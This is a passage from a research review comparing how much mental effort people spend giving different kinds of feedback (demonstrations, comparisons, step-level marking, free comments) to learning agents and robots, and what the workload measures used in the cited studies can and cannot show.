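The other common brain measure is fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy). A headband shines infrared light into the front of the head and uses the light that returns to estimate changes in blood oxygen, which rises in active parts of the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or steered a robot arm, a lunar lander and the bird in the game Flappy Bird. They wanted an agent to learn from brain signals whether it was doing well, so that people wouldn't have to give feedback deliberately. They were not trying to measure workload,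 but workload studies would face the same practical limits.

The fNIRS signal lags behind events by 5 to 7 seconds, and an agent that acts twice a second takes 10 to 14 actions in that time. fNIRS could therefore help compare a block of simple feedback with a block of explanations, but it couldn't show which single message was hard to give. Calibrating the device also required 20 seconds of rest before each task, and the researchers list movement and other noise among its limitations.

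Signals also vary considerably between people. Programs trained on one person's recordings distinguished good from poor agent behaviour in new recordings of the same person with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.79. Programs trained on a group and tested on a new person scored between 0.44 and 0.54, where guessing would score 0.50. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training set raised the scores to between 0.52 and 0.57. A workload detector might transfer better between people, but it would probably still need calibrating for each trainer.

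Santaniello and colleagues also used the NASA-TLX, and people rated steering as more demanding than watching on nearly every scale. This is consistent with the idea that demonstrating takes more effort than observing. However, everyone did the watching tasks first, so tiredness may have contributed to the difference.

Kuo and colleagues reviewed methods that measure workload from bodily signals and found no consensus on which signal is the most reliable. All of these methods need equipment that most annotators and robot owners don't have.

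### Why the measures disagree

These instruments often differ on which of two tasks is harder, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Koppol and colleagues, for instance, found that two measures gave conflicting results for the same trainers.

The best-known explanation comes from research on learning, in *A comparison of three measures of cognitive load* (DeLeeuw and Mayer, 2008). Students watched a narrated animation about electric motors. During the lesson, they pressed a key whenever the background changed colour and occasionally rated their mental effort. Afterwards, they rated how difficult the lesson had been.

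DeLeeuw and Mayer varied the lesson in two ways. They gave some students on-screen text that repeated the narration, to add extraneous load. They also made some of the sentences more complex, to raise intrinsic load. Finally, they compared students who did well on a later problem-solving test with those who did badly. They took this as a sign of germane load, the effort that goes into making sense of the material. (Sweller has since stopped treating germane load as a separate category.)

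| What differed | Measure that responded most |
|---|---|
| Redundant text on the screen (extraneous load) | Response time on the secondary task |
| Complexity of the sentences (intrinsic load) | Effort ratings during the lesson |
| Success on the later test (germane load) | Difficulty rating after the lesson |

Zu and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had replicated the main results.

If the pattern also holds for trainers, an interface that makes people type the coordinates of an imagined door might mainly slow their responses to a secondary task, while the search for a suitable door might mainly raise their effort ratings. A researcher who used only one of these measures could then blame the message for a fault in the interface, or miss the fault.

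This result may not apply to trainers judging an agent, because it comes from students learning about motors. The colour change and the redundant text were also both visual. Response times may have been sensitive to the text because the two competed for the students' visual attention, not because secondary tasks are generally better at detecting extraneous load. A tone instead of a colour change might have produced a different result.

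Measures of the same type can also disagree. In the typing experiment, Babaei and colleagues also used the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, in which people rate how much they used each of 17 mental and physical processes, such as short-term memory. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with NASA-TLX scores, although the same people filled in both questionnaires about the same task. Babaei and colleagues suspect that "mental workload" may be just a name for whatever a given scale measures. A less drastic reading is that workload has several parts and each instrument captures some of them. On either view, a claim that explanations "increase workload" is incomplete without the measure used.

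### Forecasts from simulated users

Researchers who already use simulated trainers may also want to simulate the workload. In September 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict people's NASA-TLX scores before anyone had tried the task.

In one study, 162 people each did one of three assigned activities: writing emails, shopping on a mock website or solving a mystery with a chatbot. Everyone did three versions of their activity. One was a baseline, one was more complex, and one was no more complex than the baseline but badly presented, for example with product names hidden until the user pointed at them. People filled in the raw NASA-TLX after each version.

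An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks. In some runs it only read the materials, and in others it wrote the emails, clicked through the website or talked to the chatbot. The researchers told it either to answer as an AI or to imagine being a person. Its ratings were closest to people's when it did the task and was told to imagine being a person. The correlation with people's average ratings was highest for the chatbot task, at 0.834.

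That figure probably overstates how useful the forecasts are for comparing designs. Kuo and colleagues calculated it across all six scales together, so the agent could improve it simply by predicting that typing involves little physical demand. The overall scores, converted here to a 0–100 scale, show more of the errors.

| Activity | Who rated it | Baseline | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
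| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Email | Agent | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Website | Agent | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot | Agent | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The agent correctly predicted that both altered versions would be more demanding than the baseline, but it ranked the two altered versions in the wrong order for both the website and the emails. For the emails, the difference in people's ratings was small and only marginally significant, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 made the same mistake. For the website, the agent never mentioned the hidden product names in its explanations, which may be why it underestimated how demanding the bad presentation was.

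The agent's ratings for email and the chatbot were far too low in absolute terms. Kuo and colleagues could correct much of this by fitting a line between the agent's ratings and people's, but this requires ratings from people first.

None of the three activities involved training an agent. The results suggest that a simulated user might correctly predict that adding a reason to every "no" increases workload, but few people would doubt that anyway. Choosing between a counterfactual action and a step-level explanation is more like comparing the two altered websites, and Kuo and colleagues advise caution with such comparisons. They present the method as a way to improve designs before testing them on people, not as a replacement for those tests.

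| Instrument | What it can show about a trainer | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | How demanding and frustrating the session felt | Less frustration can hide harder thinking in the total |
| Paas scale | Reported effort, block by block | A low rating may come from someone who gave up |
| Secondary task | Spare attention while giving feedback | Pauses speed up responses, and the extra task can delay feedback |
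| Response time | How long each message takes | Typing, waiting and caution also take time |
| Errors and consistency | Whether the quality of feedback holds up | Extra effort can keep quality high |
| Pupil size and heart rate | Changes during the session, without questions | Light, movement, speech and stress |
| EEG | Quick reactions to single events | Blinking, speech and movement |
| fNIRS | Sustained load over a block of feedback | A lag of several seconds and large differences between people |
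| Simulated users | Whether a change is likely to add workload | Wrong levels, and sometimes the wrong order |

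## Which kinds of feedback proved harder to give when workload was measured?

Studies that propose a new kind of feedback usually test how well an agent learns from it. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) measured how hard several kinds were for people to give. They had 144 people demonstrate, judge, compare or mark behaviour, and recorded their effort ratings, frustration, speed and responses to a secondary task.

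### Classifying feedback by counting

Koppol and colleagues first classified kinds of feedback by counting what the person receives and what they can send back. They call whatever the software presents to the person a query, and they use four quantities:

- Query size is the number of the agent's actions in the query. One clip of T actions has size T, and N clips have size N × T.
- Response size is the number of separate items in the person's answer.
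- Intervention options are the ways of choosing which steps to respond to. The number is 0 if the person has to judge the clip as a whole.
- The response choice space is the number of different answers the person could give.

For the grid robot's clip "right, forward, forward", T is 3, and the robot has three possible actions at each step.

| Kind of feedback | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Possible answers |
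|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3³ = 27 |
| Simple feedback | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Preference comparison | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ranking of three clips | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3! = 6 |
| Marking good or bad steps | 3 | 0 to 3 | 2³ = 8 | 2³ = 8 |
| Correcting one step | 3 | 1 | 2³ = 8 | 3¹ = 3 |

A preference comparison has a response size of 2 because two clips can be ranked in two ways. The figure for corrections counts the three actions the person could enter, but not the choice of step. Counting the choice of step as well, this clip has six possible corrections, since each of its three steps could be changed to either of two other actions. Koppol and colleagues call their figures big-O estimates, meaning that they show roughly how fast the number of possible answers grows with clip length. For a 50-step clip, a preference comparison still has two possible answers, while marking has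 about 10¹⁵ and a demonstration about 10²⁴.

Koppol and colleagues expected mental workload to rise with response size and the number of possible answers. But they designed their experiment to detect differences between kinds of feedback, not to establish their causes.

### The experiment

The experiment used the simplest version of each of four kinds of feedback, which Koppol and colleagues call showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating. Half of the participants gave feedback on a lunar lander, which had to land upright between two flags, and the other half on captions for photographs.

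| Group | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Showing (demonstration) | Fly the lander with four keys | Type a one-word caption |
| Categorizing (simple feedback) | Give a video of a flight a thumbs up or down | Give a caption a thumbs up or down |
| Sorting (preference comparison) | Choose the better of two videos | Choose the better of two captions |
| Evaluating (marking) | Select the best part of a video with a slider | Select the parts of the picture that best justify a caption |

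"Evaluating" is a confusing name here, because other researchers use "evaluative" for plain approval and disapproval, so "marking" is clearer.

Everyone gave all four kinds of feedback on their task, five times each. Each task had 72 people, with three following each of the 24 possible orders. Before each block, people read instructions, saw an example of a good answer and practised. While they worked, they were also asked to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. They rated their confidence after each answer, and after each block they rated their mental effort on the Paas scale and answered the NASA-TLX question about frustration.

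Apart from the order of preference, the table lists only differences that were statistically significant.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Marking highest; comparison higher than simple feedback | Marking highest |
| Frustration | Marking highest | Marking highest |
| Time per answer | Marking longest; comparison longer than demonstration and simple feedback | Marking longest |
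| Confidence in each answer | Demonstration and simple feedback higher than comparison and marking | Demonstration highest, then simple feedback |
| Response time on the secondary task | Demonstration slower than simple feedback | Marking fastest |
| Order of preference | Demonstration, comparison, simple feedback, marking | Simple feedback, comparison, demonstration, marking |

Two figures in the paper are probably misprints. Koppol and colleagues tested whether effort ratings differed among the four kinds of feedback and reported chi-squared values of 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ for the lander and 4.44 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the captions. Values so close to zero would mean that the ratings hardly differed, but the reported p < 0.001 would require a value above 16. The printed numbers look like p-values in the wrong place. The pairwise tests don't have this problem. Koppol and colleagues lowered the significance threshold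 from 0.05 to 0.0083 to account for the six pairs, and marking differed significantly from every other kind on both tasks.

Of the four kinds of feedback, people found marking the most effortful and the most frustrating. They also took longest over it, rated it the least easy to use and ranked it last. Marking is the closest of the four to a step-level explanation, so these results suggest that step-level explanations would also be hard to give.

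Contrary to what Koppol and colleagues had expected, people rated demonstrating a landing by flying the lander as less effort than marking a video of it, and demonstration was their favourite kind of feedback on that task. Demonstration allows by far the most possible answers. If a landing takes 200 steps, there are 4²⁰⁰ ways to fly it, or about 10¹²⁰. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts. Someone flying a lander doesn't consider every possible flight, and someone naming a picture doesn't go through every word they know. Counting possible answers therefore has the same weakness as counting bits, because it includes options that never occur to the person.

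Among the other kinds, the effort ratings for the lander did rise in the expected order, from simple feedback to comparison to marking. Simple feedback and comparison both have two possible answers, so the number of answers can't explain why comparison took more effort. But a comparison has twice the query size, because people had to watch two videos instead of one. The second video probably also accounts for much of the extra time.

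### Why the secondary task disagreed

In the caption task, people responded to the pink circle faster while marking than while giving any other kind of feedback. Slower responses normally indicate a higher workload, so by this measure marking was the easiest kind of feedback, although people rated it the hardest. In the lander task, the only significant difference was that people responded more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down.

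Koppol and colleagues point out that people took longer to give the kinds of feedback they rated as more effortful, and suggest that the extra time gave them more chances to respond to the circle. They add that other unknown factors may affect how much effort people perceive, and that DeLeeuw and Mayer's measures also disagreed.

Their explanation is plausible for the captions. The picture doesn't move, so someone selecting parts of it can safely look away to check the circle between clicks, which would lower the average response time. A lander, however, keeps falling while its pilot looks at the circle. The pilot's fingers are also busy with other keys, which may slow the response without any extra thought. This remains a conjecture.

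It is also possible that both measures were right. In answering the Paas question about how much mental effort the kind of feedback demanded, people may have taken into account how long it went on. Marking could then be more work in total but less intense from moment to moment. The ratings of frustration and confidence don't settle this, because a long or unclear task can worsen both. It is fairly safe to conclude that people experienced marking as the most effortful kind of feedback, but it is uncertain whether it took up the largest share of their attention while they were doing it.

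### What the experiment leaves open

The marking task may have been harder than a step-level explanation would be. In Karalus's method, the trainer chooses between two clips and then marks the steps that decided the choice. People in this experiment saw one clip and had to select its best part, with no earlier choice to explain. Half of the flights had failed, and it isn't obvious which part of a failed landing is the best. Wrong captions raise a similar problem, because nothing in the picture justifies them. Some of the effort may have come from being asked for the best part, and a trainer who already knows why they preferred a clip might mark it quickly. Nobody in the experiment both compared two clips and marked them, so the results don't measure how much work marking adds to a comparison.

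Koppol and colleagues did not test corrections, counterfactual feedback or free speech in the experiment, although corrections appear in the classification. Each person answered only 20 questions, too few to show whether tiredness over several hours would change which kinds of feedback were harder to give. The researchers had prepared the flights by hand and no agent learned from the answers, so people never saw their feedback take effect or the same mistake come back.

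The experiment also didn't establish whether the feedback was good. Koppol and colleagues estimated performance from how long people took and how confident they were, but someone could find the lander easy to fly, feel confident and still crash every time.

### Demonstrations compared with watching and choosing

Santaniello and colleagues also used a lunar lander, and their results seem at first to contradict those of Koppol and colleagues. Their participants rated steering an agent as more demanding than watching one, and they gave steering the lander particularly high ratings on all six NASA-TLX scales. They called watching the lander and the bird in Flappy Bird "boring".

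But the people who watched the agent only had to reflect on how well it was doing, without entering a judgement, so they did less than someone who gives simple feedback. The two results are compatible if flying a lander takes more effort than watching it, but less than watching it and then marking the best part.

A more useful comparison is between demonstrations and preference comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people choose between simulated motions of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. They compared these people's NASA-TLX ratings with those of 12 people in an earlier study who had corrected a robot arm by guiding it by hand. In both groups, the robot explained which aspect of the task it was unsure about.

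| NASA-TLX rating | Choosing between motions | Guiding the arm by hand | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| All six scales | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Five scales, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Most of the gap between the totals comes from moving the arm. Without physical demand, the difference is only 2.6 points, and Merker and colleagues found no evidence that choosing increased cognitive workload. But they can't rule out a difference, because the published test implies a 95% confidence interval that runs roughly from 9 points higher for choosing to 15 points higher for guiding. The groups also came from separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

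Some comparisons are harder to make than others. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which pairs of behaviours to show, the median NASA-TLX score was 1.83 with its own pairs, and 2.33 and 2.67 with the pairs that two other methods chose. In the study by Merker and colleagues, people also reported a lower workload when the robot told them which aspect to concentrate on (p = 0.002). Whether comparisons are harder or easier than demonstrations therefore depends on which comparisons people have to make.

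*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports workload scores from eight people who gave a related kind of feedback by rating single clips. They generally did not find this difficult, but they gave no other kind of feedback for comparison.

### Describing a reaction in words

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* found that commenting freely was easier than picking an option, even though people had to find the words themselves. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot that fetched objects in a kitchen, and expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Each person used three methods in a varied order: a questionnaire with fixed settings, comparisons between pairs of settings, and comments in their own words, by speech or text.

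The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The full set of comparisons had 153 pairs, but the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes, when people had completed about 41. On average, people rated the comments better than the comparisons on all six NASA-TLX scales. They also rated the comments less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, even though the comments took about two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the comments than for the questionnaire, which the researchers attribute to one person who was exhausted from just having done the comparisons.

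This is the clearest case in which people could say more and reported less mental demand. With a comment such as "that scared me", people report a reaction they already have, while with the questionnaire they have to translate it into settings for speed and distance. A language model translated the comments afterwards. The difference between comments and comparisons is less informative, because people were rating half an hour of comparisons against six minutes of commenting. At about 44 seconds per comparison, they could have compared only eight or nine pairs in six minutes.

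The comments also averaged only 73 words and covered the whole task, whereas a trainer who corrects a learning agent may have to explain one mistake after another. The robot in the videos was not learning, and nobody had to work out what a better action would have been.

### Adding a reason to a choice

In many of the proposed methods, people give their usual judgement and then add something to it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tested the cost of two such additions. They recruited 36 people online to choose between imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. Everyone answered 30 questions, in one of three versions with 12 people each:

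- The plain version asked which mushroom was better.
- The feature version also asked which mushroom was better on each feature.
- The description version also asked people to describe in words which features mattered.

People who answered the feature version found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), were more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03) than people who made only the plain choice. None of these differences was significant for the description version. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every feature.

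That conclusion may be right, but the experiment is an odd basis for it. According to the paper, people who wrote descriptions also answered the questions about each feature, so they did everything the feature version required and more, yet reported less difficulty. Perhaps thinking about which features mattered made the other questions easier. With 12 people per version, chance differences between the groups are at least as likely an explanation. The tests were also one-tailed, which halves the p-values, and the difference in time would have missed the usual significance threshold in a two-tailed test.

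The reasons for a choice were also unusually easy to find. Peng and colleagues told people how to score the mushrooms and asked them to choose by those rules, so people could use the rules to describe what mattered. A trainer with their own preferences may have to work out why they prefer one clip to another.

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), ten students compared ways for a car to drive. In one part of the study they answered 20 plain comparisons, and in the other they also said which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for each choice. On a seven-point scale, they rated the feature questions 5.8 on average for usefulness and 6.3 for helping them compare. The study used no workload scale and reports no times, so it doesn't show how much extra work the questions were.

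A pilot for the study does suggest that a reason can make the main choice more accurate. Basu and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person chooses the better of two options is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

where d is how much better it is and β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they guess. The estimate of β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with feature questions. If d is 0.5, the person picks the better option 69% of the time in the plain version and 94% of the time with feature questions.

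The feature questions may not fully explain the difference between the two versions, because the software also chose different pairs for each. The two items in a pair shown with a feature question differed in only a few respects, which may have made them easier to compare. If that is the reason, an interface could offer the easier pairs without the question.

Newman, Wang and colleagues studied a more open-ended kind of reason in *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*. They had 75 people decide whether each of 20 photographs showed a concept, such as a crossroads, and explain the decision in writing. The explanations averaged 29 words. The study can't show how much time or effort they required, because everyone had to write them, nobody rated their effort, and the software made people spend at least a minute on each. But a written reason may still leave work for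 someone else, since 40% of the explanations never connected the evidence to the concept. A trainer might likewise mention the robot's right turn and the door without adding that the turn took the robot away from the door.

### Marking regions of an image

Marks on a picture can be quick to enter when software prepares most of them. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which three graduate students trained an agent in a driving game. In one condition, the students gave only "good" or "bad" feedback. In the other, they also marked the parts of the screen that mattered, such as the lanes and the cars ahead. A program detected these objects and tracked them from frame to frame, so the students could remove irrelevant marks instead of drawing every box.

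In at most 30 minutes, the students gave an average of 2,405 judgements without marks or 2,026 with them. If both conditions used the full half hour, this is one judgement every 0.75 seconds without marks and one every 0.89 seconds with them, so the marks added about 19% to the time per judgement. Guan and colleagues conclude that giving a visual explanation adds little burden.

These rates are too fast for anyone to make a separate decision about each item. The software applied each message to all the frames from the preceding 0.2 to 2 seconds, so the totals may count frames instead of key presses. In that case, 0.14 seconds is not the time it takes to mark a picture. Three students are also too few to represent other trainers, and the researchers did not ask them how hard they had to think. The study is reasonable evidence that good object tracking can keep marking from slowing people down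 much, but it provides little evidence about the effort of deciding what to mark.

### Annotating the output of language models

Marking a long text is similar to marking a recording of a learning agent, and companies pay text annotators by the hour, so researchers have reason to measure their time. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected two kinds of feedback on answers to factual questions from the same group of workers. Both kinds took about six minutes per question, but the workers did different amounts of work in that time.

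For preferences, workers read four answers and compared them in all six possible pairs. For fine-grained feedback, they read one answer, marked irrelevant or false passages, identified any missing information and rewrote the answer without the errors. Suppose that reading the question and its background takes r minutes in both cases, that workers spend x minutes on each answer when comparing, and that they spend y minutes on the single answer when marking and rewriting. Then

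r + 4x = 6 and r + y = 6,

so y = 4x whatever the value of r. Marking and rewriting an answer took about four times as long as judging it for a comparison. The figure includes the rewriting, which may have been the slowest part, so it doesn't give the cost of marks alone.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring that effort in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators read two long answers to a difficult question, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons for each highlight and then chose the better answer. A language model revised the answers afterwards, so the annotators did no rewriting. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds needed just to choose the better answer.

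The difference of 36 seconds per pair is surprisingly small. In each pair, annotators made about ten highlights and ticked nearly four reasons for each, about 40 ticks in total. If the comparison itself had taken as long as before, they would have had only about 3.5 seconds per highlight. They probably saved time on the comparison, since marking the faults in both answers left them less to decide when choosing between them. CH-Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a plain choice already required people to read both answers carefully and form reasons for their preference, so recording the reasons added little.

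This may also explain why marking seems so much less demanding here than in the lunar lander experiment. Giving a short flight a thumbs up takes little more than watching it, so finding the best part adds a lot of work. Annotators spend seven minutes reading and comparing two long answers before marking anything, and they do much of the search for faults while reading. However, the language-model figures measure only time, not how hard the annotators had to think.

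Agreement between annotators is another hint about difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that their workers agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better, and attribute this to the more concrete definitions of the errors. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators highlighted what they liked or disliked. They agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on the exact highlights. They may have noticed different faults, but the contrast between the studies suggests that marking false sentences and marking what you dislike are different mental tasks, even though both produce highlighted text.

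## Why does the workload change with the task, the interface and the person?

Marking was the most effortful kind of feedback for people watching a lunar lander, but it added only 9% to the time annotators spent comparing two long answers. Contrasts like this seem to support Karalus and Lindner's view that researchers have to evaluate workload case by case, though varying workload doesn't always require a new test for each case.

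Suppose trainers rate the effort of saying "no" to the grid robot at 2 in an empty room and 4 in a crowded one. If they rate "turn left instead" at 3 and 5, the crowded room makes both messages harder, but the correction is rated one point higher than "no" in either room. A researcher could measure that difference once and apply it elsewhere. If the correction is rated 3 and 7, the extra effort it takes depends on the room. If it is rated 3 and 3, it is harder than "no" in the empty room but easier in the crowded one. Only these last two patterns, which statisticians call interactions, require separate tests in each room.

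To find an interaction, researchers have to run the same comparison on at least two tasks, interfaces or groups of people. Koppol and colleagues did this with two tasks, but few others have.

### When the trainer can't see everything

In Feigh and Krening's four-agent experiment, trainers could see the whole maze, and the agent that waited two seconds before obeying was the most frustrating. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (2021), Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues compared similar agents in a Minecraft maze. Trainers had a view from the agent's position and an angled view from above that showed only part of the maze. The agent had to find another character near the end of the maze.

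Each participant trained four agents with the arrow keys. One agent obeyed each key press for a single step and another for five steps. A third had a 60% chance of obeying. The fourth stood still for two seconds and then obeyed for one step. In a second experiment, the researchers added water to the maze. An agent that entered the water failed the task and received a negative reward.

| | Whole maze visible | Part hidden, no penalties | Part hidden, penalties |
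|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| How they gave advice | Speech | Arrow keys | Arrow keys |
| Hazard | Radiation | None | Water |
| What the delayed agent did after two seconds | Followed advice for five steps | Followed advice for one step | Followed advice for one step |
| Most frustrating agent | Delayed | Obeyed by chance | Obeyed by chance |
| Frustration with the delayed agent | Highest | Similar to the agents that always obeyed at once | Lowest |

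When the maze had water, the delayed agent frustrated people the least, even though it took much longer to train than in the maze without water. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay when part of the world is hidden, to give the trainer time to decide. This makes sense because a trainer who can see the whole route has already decided and only has to wait, while one who has just turned a corner and found water needs a moment to think.

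But the experiment differed from the earlier one in other ways besides hiding part of the maze. The delayed agent took one step after its pause instead of five, so a wrong instruction did less harm. The trainers pressed keys instead of speaking, and the game and the learning algorithm were different. Any of these changes could have made the delay more acceptable.

The two hidden mazes are easier to compare because the main difference between them was the water. Trainers gave more advice and were more frustrated in the maze with water. However, the experiments tested separate groups, and neither included a rating of mental demand.

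Frustration is a poor substitute for a measure of workload. When trainers explained in their own words what made the agents frustrating, 67% of those in the maze without water mentioned whether the agent followed advice, and only 24% mentioned effort. In the maze with water, the figures were 50% and 7%.

There was one sign of tiredness. Without water, trainers gave less advice to agents they trained in the second half of the session, except to the one that obeyed by chance. Srivastava and colleagues suggest fatigue or loss of interest. (They print an F value of 0.25 for this effect next to a p-value of 0.003, and the two can't both be right. The other figures in the same table imply an F of about 9.2, which fits the p-value.)

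### Questions that interrupt the trainer

A trainer may also be doing something else. A robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves has to learn how to pick up unfamiliar food, and it can ask the diner for help. But the diner may be watching television, and too many questions could spoil the meal. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, tried to predict how much load each question would add, so that the robot could consider it before asking.

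The first study was online and involved 89 people without disabilities. On one side of the screen, participants had nothing to do, sums to work out or a video to transcribe. On the other, an imaginary robot asked them an easy or hard question every one or two minutes. They answered by choosing a food's name from a list, drawing a box around the food, or writing in their own words, for instance to explain why the robot had failed to pick up a piece of melon. Of the three, the answers in people's own words are the closest to the explanations that a trainer might give a learning agent.

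After every answer, people filled in five of the NASA-TLX scales. Banerjee and colleagues combined three of them into a score from 0 to 1:

workload = 0.4 × mental demand + 0.2 × time pressure + 0.4 × effort.

Leaving out frustration has an advantage, because less frustration can't hide harder thinking in the total. The researchers then used linear regression on 4,272 ratings to fit a model of the form

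CLₜ = γ CL₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · qₜ₋ᵢ + w₀.

CLₜ is the current workload and CL₀ is the workload at the start. Time advances in ten-second steps, and qₜ₋ᵢ describes the difficulty and form of any question asked i steps ago, along with what else the person was doing. The regression fits γ, w₀ and the weights wᵢ to bring the predictions as close as possible to people's ratings. The version that ran on the robot used five steps, so it covered the previous 40 seconds.

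This version had a mean squared error of 0.057 on ratings that were not used to fit it, compared with 0.094 for always guessing the average starting workload. The error was about 39% lower, so the questions and distractions do help to predict workload. But the model's root mean squared error was 0.24, which is about one step on the five-point scales that people filled in, so a robot that relied on it could easily mistake a moderate load for a high one.

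The results on timing are less informative than the design suggests. Models that used data from up to five minutes earlier predicted no better than a model that used only the current question. Perhaps the load from one question fades before the next arrives. However, the questions were at least a minute apart, so a 40-second window would rarely have contained an earlier one. The data can't show what happens when a robot asks three questions in quick succession, which is quite likely during a meal.

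Banerjee and colleagues report how well the model predicts but not its fitted weights, so their results don't show whether explaining a failure was harder than choosing a label, or how much the transcription added to the workload. The study varied both for every participant, so it could have tested whether a busy person finds explanations especially hard.

#### How the robot decides whether to ask

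The robot has six ways of using its fork, which differ in the angle and rotation. For each, it estimates the chance of success, with a margin of uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues' algorithm, LinUCB-QG, then works as follows:

1. It finds the two actions with the highest estimated chances.
2. It takes the most optimistic value for the second-best action and subtracts the most pessimistic value for the best one. The result is the gap, G.
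3. It predicts the workload, CL, that a question would cause now.
4. It asks if G is greater than w × CL, where w is a number that the designers set. Otherwise it acts without help.

Suppose the robot estimates that its best action for a carrot has a 0.8 chance of success and the next best has a 0.5 chance, each with a margin of 0.1. The gap is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the best action is still better in the worst case, and the robot acts without asking. For a banana, it might estimate 0.5 and 0.4, each with a margin of 0.3, which makes the gap 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If w is 1, the robot asks when the predicted workload is 0.4 but tries the banana by itself when the predicted workload is 0.6.

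Eighteen people without mobility limitations tested a real robot with banana, carrot and melon. They answered its questions aloud. Each person tried the algorithm, a robot that never asked questions and one that asked about every food, in varying order.

| | Never asked | LinUCB-QG | Always asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per plate | 0 | 1.72 | 3 |
| Foods picked up, out of 3 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.67 |
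| Mental burden afterwards | 1.25 | 2.33 | 3.14 |
| Change in workload score | −0.03 | +0.22 | +0.41 |

The robot using LinUCB-QG picked up nearly as much food as the robot that always asked, but raised the workload score by about half as much. It usually asked about the banana and handled the carrot and melon without asking.

LinUCB-QG's questions were no easier to answer. Compared with never asking, the workload score rose by about 0.14 per question with LinUCB-QG and about 0.15 when the robot always asked. The reduction in workload seems to come from asking fewer questions, not from choosing better moments to ask. The algorithm had little chance to choose better moments because the researchers had it enter every question into the workload model as easy, multiple-choice and free of distraction.

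The comparison with the robot that never asked questions is also flawed. Before trying each method, people rated how burdened they felt, but afterwards they rated how burdened they felt "because of the robot querying you". Someone whose robot had asked nothing could hardly give a high rating. The comparison between LinUCB-QG and constant questions is more reliable, since people had questions to rate with both methods.

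In simulations, asking questions constantly gave the best overall result when the researchers weighted success at least as heavily as workload. So even if designers could predict workload perfectly, they would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

### How the message gets into the machine

*How Should We Teach Robots?* is the best available comparison of interfaces, because its eight participants taught a robot arm the same three tasks by hand-guiding, joystick and gesture. They rated the mental demand of hand-guiding at 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.86 for the joystick and 3.71 for gestures.

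A likely reason is that joystick users have to split the movement into separate shifts and rotations and remember which button does what, while someone who guides the arm by hand simply moves it. This is extraneous load, as when a trainer has to type the coordinates of an imagined door.

The joystick's disadvantage in time also grew with the difficulty of the task.

| Task | Hand-guiding | Joystick | Joystick time ÷ hand-guiding time |
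|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 1.5 |
| Touch a point with a probe | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 2.0 |
| Wrap a cable | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 2.7 |

The interface's effect on time depended on the task. Participants rated each method's workload across all the tasks together, so the results don't show whether mental demand followed the same pattern. The slower interface was also sometimes more successful. When the robot replayed demonstrations of picking up a peg, those recorded with the joystick succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 88% for those recorded by hand-guiding.

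There is no comparable evidence for the interfaces that people might use to correct a learning agent.

| Interface | What researchers have measured | What remains unknown or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Key press | Bignold and colleagues recorded accuracy and participation with a half-second limit | Whether a key takes less thought than speech for the same message |
| Slider over a recording | Koppol and colleagues found high effort when people marked videos this way | How much of the effort came from the slider and how much from finding the best part |
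| Dragging objects into a counterfactual state | No workload results | Karalus and Lindner propose it for grid worlds |
| Speech | Krening and Feigh measured frustration, and Banerjee and colleagues workload | Karalus and Lindner propose that software could extract counterfactuals from speech |

Each of these studies paired a particular kind of message with a particular interface. For example, people marked videos with a slider, but never by pressing a key as the recording played. The high ratings for marking could therefore reflect a difficult judgement, an awkward slider or both.

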